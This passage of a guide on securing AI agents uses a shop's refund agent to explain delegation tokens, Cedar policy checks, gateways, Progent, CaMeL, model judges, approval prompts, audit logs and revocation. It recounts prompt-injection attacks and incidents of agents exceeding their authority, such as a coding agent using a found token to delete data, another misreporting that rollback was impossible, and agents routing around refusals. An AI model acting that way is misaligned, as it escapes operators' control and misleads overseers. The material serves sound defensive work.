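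### What a valid chain doesn't prove

The main objection to all these mechanisms is that they prove who passed authority to whom, but not that the action is what the user wanted. Suppose Marta had only typed "sort out ticket 7710", meaning the broken kettle. The customer also bought a €95 coffee machine, and the ticket contains a false claim that it broke too. The refund agent accepts the claim and requests a token to refund the coffee machine. The amount is below both Marta's limit and the agent's, so every exchange succeeds and every signature is valid. The log correctly shows that Marta delegated to the refund agent, although she never meant the shop to refund the coffee machine.

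Surapani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of record that an access decision needs. One shows who holds authority and who passed it to them, and the other shows where the information behind an action came from. The token chain records only delegation, so it doesn't show that the claim about the coffee machine came from the ticket. Authority can also go out of date during a task. If Marta learns at 10:02 that the customer has already received a replacement kettle, the refund agent's token is still valid until 10:07.

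The seriousness of the objection depends on who supplies the details. In the worked example, the refund agent supplied the order number and the amount. The shop could instead have Marta select the kettle in her support application, which would put the order and the €38 limit into the token it sends to the refund agent. The authorisation server would then refuse a later request for the coffee machine. The chain would be good evidence that the refund matched Marta's request, though she could still be wrong about the kettle.

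This works only if the user can specify the details in advance. For vaguer requests, South and colleagues made a separate proposal in 2025. As Surapani and colleagues summarise it, delegation should be authenticated, authorised and auditable, and systems should translate permissions in ordinary language into access settings that people can review. South's white paper suggests that AI could help with the translation, but has the user approve the original instruction. Letting people review the settings, as in the earlier proposal, is safer because models often produced faulty Cedar policies in tests by Zhou and colleagues. Somebody should review the translated permissions before they take effect.

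Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South also describes, records a shopper's intent directly by turning the instruction into a signed Intent Mandate. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, the shopper signs a Cart Mandate for those specific items, or the agent creates one if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. The signatures provide strong evidence of what the shopper approved. But if Marta signed "sort out ticket 7710", her signature wouldn't show whether she approved a refund for the coffee machine, and someone would still have to decide whether to allow it when the agent requested it.

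## Run time: checking each tool call, and when to ask a person

A token sets the limits of an agent's authority, but another component has to check each tool call against those limits and the company's rules before the call runs. For the refund agent, the refund service does this as the policy enforcement point. It uses the Cedar engine, the policy decision point, to determine whether each refund may go ahead.

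### One refund, from proposal to record

Suppose a customer paid €60 for a lamp and some bulbs, and writes that the €40 lamp arrived cracked. The refund takes eight steps:

1. The model writes a tool call with the order number and the amount. This is only text, so nothing has happened yet.
2. The agent's ordinary software adds the ticket number, the access token and the signed proof, and sends the call to the refund service.
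3. The refund service checks the token and the proof. It then uses the shop's own systems to look up who opened the ticket, who placed the order and how much of the order remains refundable.
4. The service sends the request and the facts to the decision point.
5. Cedar evaluates the rules and returns "allow".
6. The service attaches the payment company's key and forwards exactly the refund that Cedar evaluated. If the model could still change the amount, Cedar's decision would no longer cover it.
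7. The payment company makes its own checks, such as whether the original payment exists, and returns the money.
8. The service records which agent made the request, what it asked for, the facts and rule behind the decision, and the outcome. It records refusals in the same way.

If the decision point doesn't answer, the service should refuse the refund and let the agent try again later.

Steps 4 and 5 would normally tie the refund service to one product, since decision engines differ in the requests they accept. AuthZEN, an interface developed at the OpenID Foundation, gives the two points a common format. For the lamp, the request might look like this:

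```json
{
  "subject": {
    "type": "agent",
    "id": "spiffe://shop.example/production/refund-agent"
  },
  "action": { "name": "issueRefund" },
  "resource": {
    "type": "order",
    "id": "order-60417",
    "properties": { "customer": "c-2291", "refundableCents": 6000 }
  },
  "context": { "ticketCustomer": "c-2291", "amountCents": 4000 }
}
```

The decision point returns `{ "decision": true }` and can add details such as a reason. A refused refund still needs the second request, with `requestApproval` as the action.

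With this format, the shop could replace Cedar with another engine and leave the refund service largely unchanged. It would still have to ensure that `refundableCents` has the same meaning in the service and the new engine. AuthZEN also can't ensure that a call goes through an enforcement point.

### Where to put the check

A company can check calls in the agent's own code, at a gateway between the agent and its tools, or at the service that carries out the action.

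| Place | Context it has | What can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's code | The user's request, the earlier steps and the text the agent has read | A call by another route, such as a script or a separate sub-agent |
| A gateway | The token, the tool's name and the values in the call | A direct connection to the tool, using a credential the agent holds or finds |
| The service | The request and the current state of the records it would change | No call to that service, although a stolen credential may pass the check |

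Surapani and colleagues use a calendar assistant to illustrate the trade-off. A user asks it to summarise her week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send her salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up her salary and then email it to that address.

A check in the assistant's code can detect that the user asked only for a summary and that the suggestion to send an email came from an invitation, so it can block the email for that reason. It can't stop a sub-agent that reaches the email tool by another route. A gateway at the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient. Unless the token includes details of the task, the gateway has to block all outside emails or allow this one. A check inside the service catches calls that bypass the agent's code, but it can often identify only whose credential was used.

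Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers. For the refund agent, the refund service does most of the checking, because it can look up the ticket and the order, and the agent can reach the payment company only through that service.

### A gateway in practice

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, checks tool calls at a gateway. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a company stores its rules in a policy engine attached to the gateway, which evaluates each request before allowing or denying access to a tool. The rules are in Cedar, a policy language. Because they apply outside the agent's code, AWS promises the same enforcement however a developer built the agent.

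AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule for a refund tool. The rule is meant to let only a user called John process refunds, and only of $500 or less. It checks John's username and the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, so it would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $500. The shop's tests at €100 would catch this kind of boundary error.

A gateway may have little context for its decisions. The rule in this example takes the amount from the tool call and checks nothing about the order, so an agent working for John could refund $499 on anybody's order unless the tool behind the gateway checks who placed it. A company can add some of the missing context with its own code. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors*, an article on the Hong Kong college's AI site, explains that this code can run before or after each tool call, and that the gateway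 automatically records each policy decision in an audit log.

AWS's promise covers only calls that go through the gateway. PocketOS's coding agent found a token and contacted Railway directly, so its request would have bypassed a gateway in front of its approved tools. A company that relies on a gateway has to keep the tools' credentials away from the agent and make the tools reject connections that don't come from the gateway.

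### Prompt injection as borrowed authority

In the calendar example, a system can refuse both actions without recognising the invitation as malicious, because reading salaries and sending email were outside the task. Because the attacker can act only with the user's authority, Surapani and colleagues conclude that the severity of a prompt injection depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, not on how cleverly the attacker wrote the text.

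Filters that look for malicious text are still useful, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses 2 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A miss rate that would be tolerable when a chatbot only writes text is much less tolerable when an agent can make payments.

Surapani and colleagues propose three rules for the enforcement point. It should track the source of every piece of text the model has read. Once the agent has read untrusted text, it should need fresh authorisation before it changes anything. The enforcement point should also apply stricter checks to values from untrusted text.

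The refund agent reads a stranger's message before every refund, so the fresh authorisation required by the second rule can't always come from an employee. It can come from a Cedar decision based on facts from the order system. The labels also have to stay attached to any text an agent stores for later. Otherwise, if the refund agent saved "this customer never needs to return items" from a ticket as a note, it might treat the note as shop policy in a later session.

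An attacker can mislead an agent with false data alone, without giving it an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats malicious data as a separate kind of attack, with false values for financial parameters as one example. A filter that looks for commands would miss a ticket that only gives the wrong price for a kettle.

### Progent: a rule for every call

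Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a research system that writes new access rules for each task and checks every tool call against them. The paper's example is a user who asks an assistant to do whatever an email from Alice says.

A language model reads the user's request and writes the first policy, which allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account. The model then proposes a wider policy that allows the assistant to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages. When the lookup returns the name "alice", the model narrows the policy to allow Slack messages only to her.

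One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The current policy doesn't allow the assistant to send email, so Progent blocks the call. The attack could still succeed if the instruction also misled the model that writes the policies. Progent therefore has a solver compare each new policy P′ with the old one, P, and applies the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

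where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. The new policy may remove permissions but not add any. An addition needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, Slack, travel and office tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. They also used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten other scenarios. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

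| Benchmark and agent's model | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B (trained to resist injection) | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. The main drawbacks are that the model does extra work to revise the policy as tool results arrive, and that some revisions need approval. In AgentDojo, only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions that needed approval.

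In these tests, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. This makes the low attack rates more impressive, but it also means they came mostly from a model that usually wrote sensible policies, not from the solver's guarantee. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

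*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an attack that only makes the agent give a user false information. The paper also warns that hostile tool results may cause a policy update that loosens the rules. The solver detects such an update, but whoever approves these updates still has to refuse it.

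### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that one model sees the user's trusted request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts facts from untrusted text but has no access to tools. An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

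When Marta requests a refund, the plan might be to read the ticket, have the second model extract the damaged item, look up its price in the order and issue the refund. Text in the ticket can't add a step to this plan, because the planning model never reads the ticket. At worst, that text can change a value that the second model extracts.

CaMeL protects against this by labelling every value with its source and who may read it. The labels carry over to anything the program calculates from the value, and a policy checks them before each tool call. For example, the shop could require that a refund's amount come from the order record. If a hidden instruction made the second model return "€90" as the kettle's price, the number would have the ticket's label and the policy would reject the refund.

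The labels show where a claim came from but not whether it is true. The customer's statement that the kettle arrived broken can only come from the ticket, so a useful policy has to accept it. CaMeL is also a poor fit for a task like Alice's email, where the full plan depends on what the message says.

Shi and colleagues, who built an alternative called Progent, say that CaMeL affects how well agents complete tasks and requires changes to the agent's internal architecture, whereas a developer can place Progent between an existing agent and its tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so a company can use it with a model it can't modify. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because some of the language's features make plans hard to analyse before they run.

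CaMeLoT, published in September 2026, attempts that analysis anyway. It converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take, then uses a tool called a model checker to test rules against all of them. One of its rules for payments is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule forbids a payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. Rules can also cover the order of events, such as requiring a security agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL checks each call only when the agent makes it, so the agent might finish a long investigation before a check reveals that its plan lacks the approval step. CaMeLoT would reject the plan before the first tool call and send the planning model an example of what goes wrong, so the model can repair the plan.

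Nikolaou and colleagues report that their system can verify many such rules, including some from AgentDojo. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans. Facts that depend on the data, such as whether a refund is below €100, still need a check at run time.

### Fixed rules or a second model as judge

AWS argues that fixed controls outside the agent should come first, because a persuasive message can't change what they allow. But a fixed rule covers only the cases its author anticipated. If a developer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches" and means only the copies on her own computer, a rule that allows branch deletion would still let the agent delete those on the shared server.

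A second model can check a tool call against what the user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge in the company's coding agent. The branch deletion was a real incident with that agent. File reads and edits inside the project mostly skip the judge. For anything riskier, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the decision, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach the judge directly.

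The judge first runs a quick, deliberately strict check, then runs a slower one on whatever the first check flags. Together, the two checks blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. They missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 10 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

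Later tests gave better results, although they used different attacks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, planted artificial attacks in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic improved the judge, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three current Claude models in auto mode. This is probably mostly due to the models' own resistance, since attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time when the models ran without the judge. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when it had full access, and 5.83 percent of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an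 older Claude model, so the test doesn't show how the newer ones would do against attacks designed for them.

When researchers adapt their attacks to a particular model-based detector, they usually get past it far more often than expected from its scores on standard tests.

A company can combine the two methods. Classmethod's developer blog post *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes an AgentCore rule that denies a request when a classifier's score crosses a fixed threshold. A model still produces the score, so the rule is only as reliable as the model. The shop should keep its €100 limit as a plain number and use a judge only to refuse or escalate refunds that the limit allows, so that the judge's mistakes can annoy customers but can't increase a refund.

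### Ten refunds that each pass

Adding up earlier refunds on the same order doesn't help when a customer has several orders. Suppose a customer reports damage to ten orders in one day, and the agent refunds €90 on each. Every refund passes the €100 rule, and ten refunds are well below the limit of 20 an hour. The shop pays €900 without any employee seeing a request.

A daily cap of €200 per customer would limit the loss. The developers add one condition to the Cedar rule for refunds that the agent issues alone:

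```cedar
context.refundedTodayCents + context.amountCents <= 20000
```

| Refund | Already refunded today | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, €90 | €0 | €90 | Allow |
| Second, €90 | €90 | €180 | Allow |
| Third, €90 | €180 | €270 | Deny |

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the refund service has to look up the running total and send it with each new request. If the service sends zero every time, all ten refunds pass, even though the rule is correct.

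The service also has to reserve the requested amount as part of the check, and release the reservation if the payment fails. Suppose the total is €90 and two copies of the agent each request another €90 at the same moment. If the service reads the total for both before recording either, each request appears to bring it to €180, and the customer ends the day with €270.

The developers also need to change the second Cedar rule. It sends only refunds above €100 to a person, so the shop would reject the third €90 refund outright, even if all three items were broken. Adding "or the daily total would exceed €200" to that rule lets an employee decide. The cap won't stop someone who spreads claims over several customer accounts.

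Spending is easier to limit than information because a program can add up money. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of security mechanisms and found none that limits how much information an agent may gather in total for a given task. An agent could be entitled to read each of 500 customer records but have no good reason to read them all, and there is no obvious number that would limit its reading the way the €200 cap limits spending.

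### Which actions need a person

AWS and Surapani and colleagues largely agree on which actions a person should approve. Their lists include payments, changes to important production data, deletions and sending sensitive information outside the company. Surapani and colleagues would let low-risk reads go ahead with only a log entry. For the refund agent, an employee decides on refunds above €100 and on any that would exceed the daily cap. The agent's emails don't need approval, because they can go only to the address on the customer's account.

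The question "Allow this action?" gives the employee too little to judge. Surapani and colleagues want the request to show the operation, the values in the call, the data involved, the sources that influenced it and the authority behind it, with a limited set of answers. For a damaged coffee grinder, it might look like this:

| Part of the request | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund €150 of the €200 paid on order-61882, to the original card |
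| Customer | Placed the order and opened the ticket; no other refunds today |
| Reason | "The grinder arrived cracked." The customer's own claim, in ticket 7745, not yet checked |
| Why a person is deciding | The refund is above €100 |
| Answers | Approve once, approve a smaller amount, refuse |

The refund service should fill in this form from the shop's records, because a misled agent could write a summary that makes a false claim sound convincing. The approval should cover only this order and this amount, so the agent has to ask again if it changes either.

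### Why people stop reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. The company reported 93 percent in an earlier article. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic had a research vendor study 1,053 paid professional testers. In each coding session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it, while the auto mode judge blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

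The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose data is at risk. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode the default. But such bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap, or the decline within sessions.

Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved certain shell commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Adding prompts to make an agent safer may therefore lead employees to disable permission checks.

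People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about how to write the code rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans.

### Approving a plan once

The shop can apply this by having the agent request approval for a whole job with fixed limits. Suppose a manufacturer recalls an espresso machine that costs €180, and twelve customers ask for refunds. Each refund is above €100, so Marta would normally get twelve prompts. Instead, the agent submits one plan with the twelve order numbers, a maximum of €180 for each and an expiry time of 18:00. Marta checks the list against the recall notice and approves a total of €2,160.

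The refund service stores the approved plan and compares each refund with it. It marks each order as refunded after paying it, so the agent can't refund the same machine twice. A thirteenth order, or a refund of €190, needs a new approval. Similarly, Progent can narrow its policies freely but needs approval to widen them.

This works only if the plan contains limits that software can enforce. If Marta approved "handle the espresso machine recall", the model would determine what that covered, and her approval would protect the shop no better than approving twelve prompts without reading them.

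A system can also refuse first and ask a person only if the agent gets stuck. When the judge in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users should notice each request more when there are fewer of them, but they also get less practice at reviewing commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

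## Run time: monitoring, revoking, re-approving and retiring agents

Checks on individual tool calls stop only what a rule forbids. If customers discover that the refund agent accepts any damage claim below €100, refunds for false claims can pass every check, and the shop will find out only from its records. The shop then has to revoke the agent's access quickly, decide when the agent may work again and, eventually, retire it.

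### What a record has to contain

Someone who reads the record of a tool call months later should be able to tell who acted, for whom, under which rule and with what result. Surapani and colleagues describe a call by its chain of principals, operation, target, values, delegated scope, time and session, and the evidence of where its information came from. An audit record also needs the decision and the outcome. For Marta's kettle refund, it might contain:

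| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | Payout agent, copy 2, at the request of the refund agent, copy 7 |
| For whom? | Marta |
| What did the agent request? | A €38 refund on order-58213 |
| With what authority? | A token for one refund of up to €38 on that order, recorded as a hash |
| Under which rule? | The payout agent's refund rule, version 14, which returned "allow" |
| On what facts? | From the order system: €38 still refundable. From ticket 7710: the customer's claim of damage, not checked |
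| With what result? | The payment company confirmed the refund and gave it a reference number |
| When? | 10:03:12 |

The rule's version matters because rules change. If the shop raises the agent's refund limit from €20 to €100 in March, no one can tell from a record without the version whether a €60 refund in February broke the rule. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest what an agent did with their authority, and Marta could hardly do that without knowing which rule applied.

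The shop needs a record for every call rather than one for every user request. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the identity security company BeyondTrust, gives the company's figures for coding agents. Over four weeks, the agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in response to about 132,000 requests, or nearly ten per request.

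The refund service should write the records to storage that the agent can't change. An agent that can edit its log might delete error messages while tidying up, or a hidden instruction might tell it to erase a theft. To make tampering visible, the service can include in each record a hash of the one before:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function. If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in record 501. An intruder who controls the storage could recalculate every later hash, so the service should regularly send the latest hash to a separate system.

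### Why the receiving system's log is better evidence

An agent can also write its own account of what it did. The Mitiga executive who criticised the October practices in TechRadar argues for relying instead on the log of the system that received the request.

The payment company's log shows whether money left the shop's account. The agent's own report may be wrong, as when Replit's agent said a rollback was impossible. The receiving system can also record requests that arrive by an unexpected route. PocketOS's agent contacted Railway directly, so a log of calls to the agent's approved tools could have missed the deletion, but Railway was able to record it.

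Each day, the shop can compare the payment company's list of refunds with the refund service's records. A refund that appears only on the payment company's list suggests that somebody used the payment key without going through the refund service.

The receiving system's log has gaps too. The payment company can't see which ticket led to a refund, so investigators still need the agent's messages and tool calls to work out why it acted. Somebody also has to read the logs. When Anthropic's models broke into real companies during tests, the two companies Anthropic had contacted by the time it published had not noticed the break-ins.

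### What NIST, NSA and CISA recommend

Three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, issued joint advice on 16 October 2026 under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The refund agent is much simpler, but the shop can use much of the advice.

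The practices deal with what the agencies call a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. An example is a refund agent that, after the service refuses a refund, finds another way to pay it on its own initiative. Actions caused by prompt injection don't count, because an attacker instructed them, so it is an ordinary security incident if a hidden line in a ticket makes the agent pay the wrong customer.

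The BeyondTrust article objects that this distinction is hard to apply during an incident, because responders often don't know why the agent acted, though they do have its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. The objection seems right, so the shop should start by cutting off the agent's access in both kinds of incident.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend preparing by limiting each agent's access to what its tasks require, restricting its network connections to an approved list, and building ways to stop it quickly. They advise organisations to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

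National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that, to detect trouble, an organisation define what each agent may do and monitor four layers: the model, the software around it (the harness), the host computer and the network. It also recommends placing canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its limits. For example, the shop could create a fake order that belongs to no customer. No ticket would lead the refund agent to that order, so any attempt to read it should set off an alarm.

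The agencies also advise treating a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. If the shop uses a second model to look for suspicious refunds, that model will read the same tickets as the agent, so an instruction hidden in a ticket might mislead both.

When something goes wrong, the organisation should automatically stop the affected run, pause similar agents and keep the evidence, including the calls its systems rejected. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. In the shop's case, the refund service would stop paying if it couldn't write its records.

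### Whether the practices leave out identity

The TechRadar article criticizes the four monitoring layers for leaving out identities and access tokens, and the list in the National Law Review summary supports this. But the criticism would not hold for the document as a whole, because its introduction to preparation includes credential management. Its first practice applies least privilege and refers to the identity and access part of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The response stage includes revoking any credentials the agent accessed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that the document refers to NIST IR 8587, the September guidance on protecting tokens.

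BeyondTrust's expert considers identity the strongest part of the practices, although the word rarely appears in them. Both critics work for security vendors, so neither is neutral, but their views are compatible because the agencies cover identity when they explain how to limit and cut off an agent but leave it out of the list of layers to watch.

The omission matters most when someone steals a credential. The attackers who stole Drift's tokens used them to connect to Salesforce directly, so the chat agent's model, harness and host might have looked normal throughout. The evidence was in Salesforce's records of how the attackers used the tokens. According to Help Net Security, NIST IR 8587 fills much of this gap by advising organisations to collect information about token use, look for signs of theft or forgery, and monitor changes to permissions.

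Monitoring identities would not be enough either. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop said conventional network, computer and identity monitoring may miss prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. The shop therefore also needs to monitor refunds, for example by comparing the number of damage claims for each product with the usual number.

### Revoking an agent's access

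Workshop participants also warned that isolating one computer may not stop an agent with access to several tools and services. To cut off the refund agent completely, an administrator has to take five steps:

1. **Disable the identity.** She deletes the agent's SPIRE entry and stops its running copies, after saving their state if this causes no delay. SPIRE now issues no new identity documents, but any existing document remains valid until it expires.
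2. **Stop new tokens.** She blocks the agent at the authorisation server, which then refuses it new tokens even if it presents a valid identity document. She also revokes any refresh tokens, which long-running agents may use to renew their access.
3. **Cancel existing tokens or wait for them to expire.** The refund service can verify a signed token without contacting the authorisation server, so it may not know that the shop has blocked the agent. It will accept the token for up to ten more minutes unless it checks a list of revoked tokens or asks the server about each one.
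4. **End sessions.** Some services check a token once and then keep the connection open. The administrator has to close these connections and remove any jobs the agent has left in a queue.
5. **Stop sub-agents.** The payout agent has its own identity and tokens, so it can finish a refund after the refund agent has stopped. The administrator has to cancel that work and revoke or outlast the payout agent's tokens for it.

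It is quicker to begin at the refund service, with a Cedar rule that overrides every permission the agent has there:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal in AgentDesign::"refund-agent",
  action,
  resource
);
```

The rule takes effect as soon as the service loads it, even if the agent's token has nine minutes left. But it covers only requests that the refund agent makes itself. When the payout agent requests a refund on the refund agent's behalf, the payout agent is the principal, so the shop needs another rule for those requests. The email and order tools also need the rule if they make their own access decisions.

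A static key is harder to revoke because only the service that issued it can cancel it, and the account holder, who has to request the cancellation, may not know it has been stolen. The BeyondTrust article makes both points about the OpenCode breach.

### Telling other services to stop

If the shop rents its help desk from another company, blocking the agent at the shop's authorisation server doesn't end a session already open at the help desk. The shop's identity provider can send the help desk a signed message that it has revoked the agent's session or changed its credential, and the help desk can then end the open session at once. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), an OpenID Foundation standard, gives companies a common format for these messages.

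CAEP reaches only services that have agreed to receive these messages, and each one decides how to respond. The two companies also must identify the agent the same way. If the help desk lists it only as "integration 12", a message about `refund-agent` may have no effect. CAEP can't cancel a static key at a service that doesn't receive the messages, and it can't recall an email or a payment.

SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) deals with accounts instead of sessions. This standard lets one system create, change and disable accounts in another. When the shop retires the agent, its identity provider can use SCIM to mark the agent's help desk account as inactive. South recommends SCIM for managing agents centrally from creation to removal. SCIM's core standard has record types only for users and groups, so the shop has to register the agent as a kind of user or use an extension.

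Disabling an account may not cancel the tokens and keys created through it. This depends on the service, so the shop should test it. CAEP and SCIM therefore work best together, because CAEP ends current access and SCIM removes the account behind it. SCIM can't reach an account that the identity provider doesn't know about, such as one a developer opened with a company credit card.

### What a delay can cost

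The possible loss from a faulty or hijacked agent depends on how fast it can spend and how long it keeps its access:

possible loss = limit × rate × (detection time + time until access ends)

Suppose the shop takes 30 minutes to notice a fault in the refund agent and then waits ten minutes for the last token to expire. A less careful shop also takes 30 minutes to notice, but its agent has no refund limit, works much faster and uses a token that lasts 24 hours.

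| | Refund agent | Less careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per refund | €100, the limit | €150, the average |
| Refunds per hour | 20 | 600 |
| Detection time | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time until access ends | 10 minutes | 24 hours |
| Possible loss | About €1,333 | €2,205,000 |

The less careful shop would gain little from better monitoring alone. If it noticed the fault after five minutes instead of 30, it would save €37,500 but could still lose more than €2.1 million. Ten-minute tokens would reduce its possible loss to €60,000. For the refund agent, faster detection would help more than shorter-lived tokens. Noticing the fault after five minutes would reduce the loss from €1,333 to €500, while one-minute tokens would reduce it only to about €1,033.

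The figure of €1,333 assumes that the agent spreads its refunds evenly over the hour. A hijacked agent could issue all 20 at once and cost the shop €2,000. If the counter resets at the start of each hour, the agent could issue 20 refunds just before 11:00 and 20 more just after, for a total of €4,000. A counter that always covers the last 60 minutes prevents this.

Detection can also take far longer than 30 minutes. The Drift theft went on for 12 days before Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens. Over 12 days, an agent that issued €2,000 of refunds an hour would cost the shop €576,000, so even strict limits can't make up for a failure to read the records.

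CISA itself has had trouble with both delays. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that a researcher found the agency's cloud keys in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered, and CISA learned of the problem only when a reporter asked about it. The agency had no response plan for GitHub or its cloud systems, so it had to write one during the incident. Replacing the keys took longer than expected because so many systems were connected. The shop can time its own revocation by practising on the test version of the agent, and it should use that figure in the calculation.

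MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports the workshop participants' warning that agent failures may develop faster than people can react. The refund service could therefore load the `forbid` rule automatically when the number of refunds rises far above normal. A false alarm would make customers wait until an employee checked it. That would do little harm with refunds, but stopping an agent that keeps a factory or hospital running could do a lot.

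### Changes that should reopen approval

An approval applies to the agent that the shop tested. Six kinds of change can make it out of date:

| Change | Why the shop should look again | How it can notice |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The agent can do something nobody assessed, alone or in combination with its other tools | The tool list differs from the approved copy |
| An altered tool description | The model may use the tool differently, or follow an instruction in the description | The description's hash has changed |
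| A new model | The permissions are the same, but the model may be easier to mislead | The model's version differs from the register |
| Changed instructions | The agent may treat the same ticket differently | The instructions differ from the approved copy |
| New data | The agent may see more private information or more text from strangers | A tool's replies contain new fields |
| A departed owner | Nobody is responsible for justifying the agent's access | The staff system reports that the owner has left |

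The release pipeline catches changes that the shop's own developers make, but not changes that another company makes after release, which cause much of the drift in tool sets. Suppose the rented help desk adds a tool that merges tickets. Each time the agent's software connects, it should compare the current tool list with the approved one and hide the new tool from the model until somebody approves it. If the description of the existing ticket tool changes, the software should stop using that tool until somebody approves the change.

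Neither comparison detects a change in the tool's behaviour if its name and description stay the same. For example, the help desk might start including attachment text when the agent reads a ticket, which would give strangers another place to hide instructions without changing the hash. The shop can catch some of these changes by reading a few test tickets every night and checking the replies for new fields or text.

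The automatic checks can run on every change, but the head of customer service needs to approve only those that affect what the agent may do, what it can read or how it performs in the attack tests. If she had to sign off every corrected spelling error, she would soon approve changes without reading them, as people do with permission prompts.

Approval can also become outdated even if the agent doesn't change, because attackers find new methods. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reports that security agencies in five countries advise organisations to keep reassessing their agents as threats change. The shop could add newly published attacks to its tests each month and reconsider the agent's approval if one works.

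An incident should also trigger re-approval. According to the National Law Review summary, the October practices recommend rebuilding the agent from verified copies and checking that its monitors, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work before it restarts. The organisation should also confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. After a fraudulent ticket, the shop could send the same ticket to the test version and check that the new rule blocks the refund.

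### Reviewing and trimming permissions

The register schedules a review of the refund agent every six months. At each review, the shop can compare its record of what the agent did with what the agent is allowed to do. A permission the agent has never used may be unnecessary.

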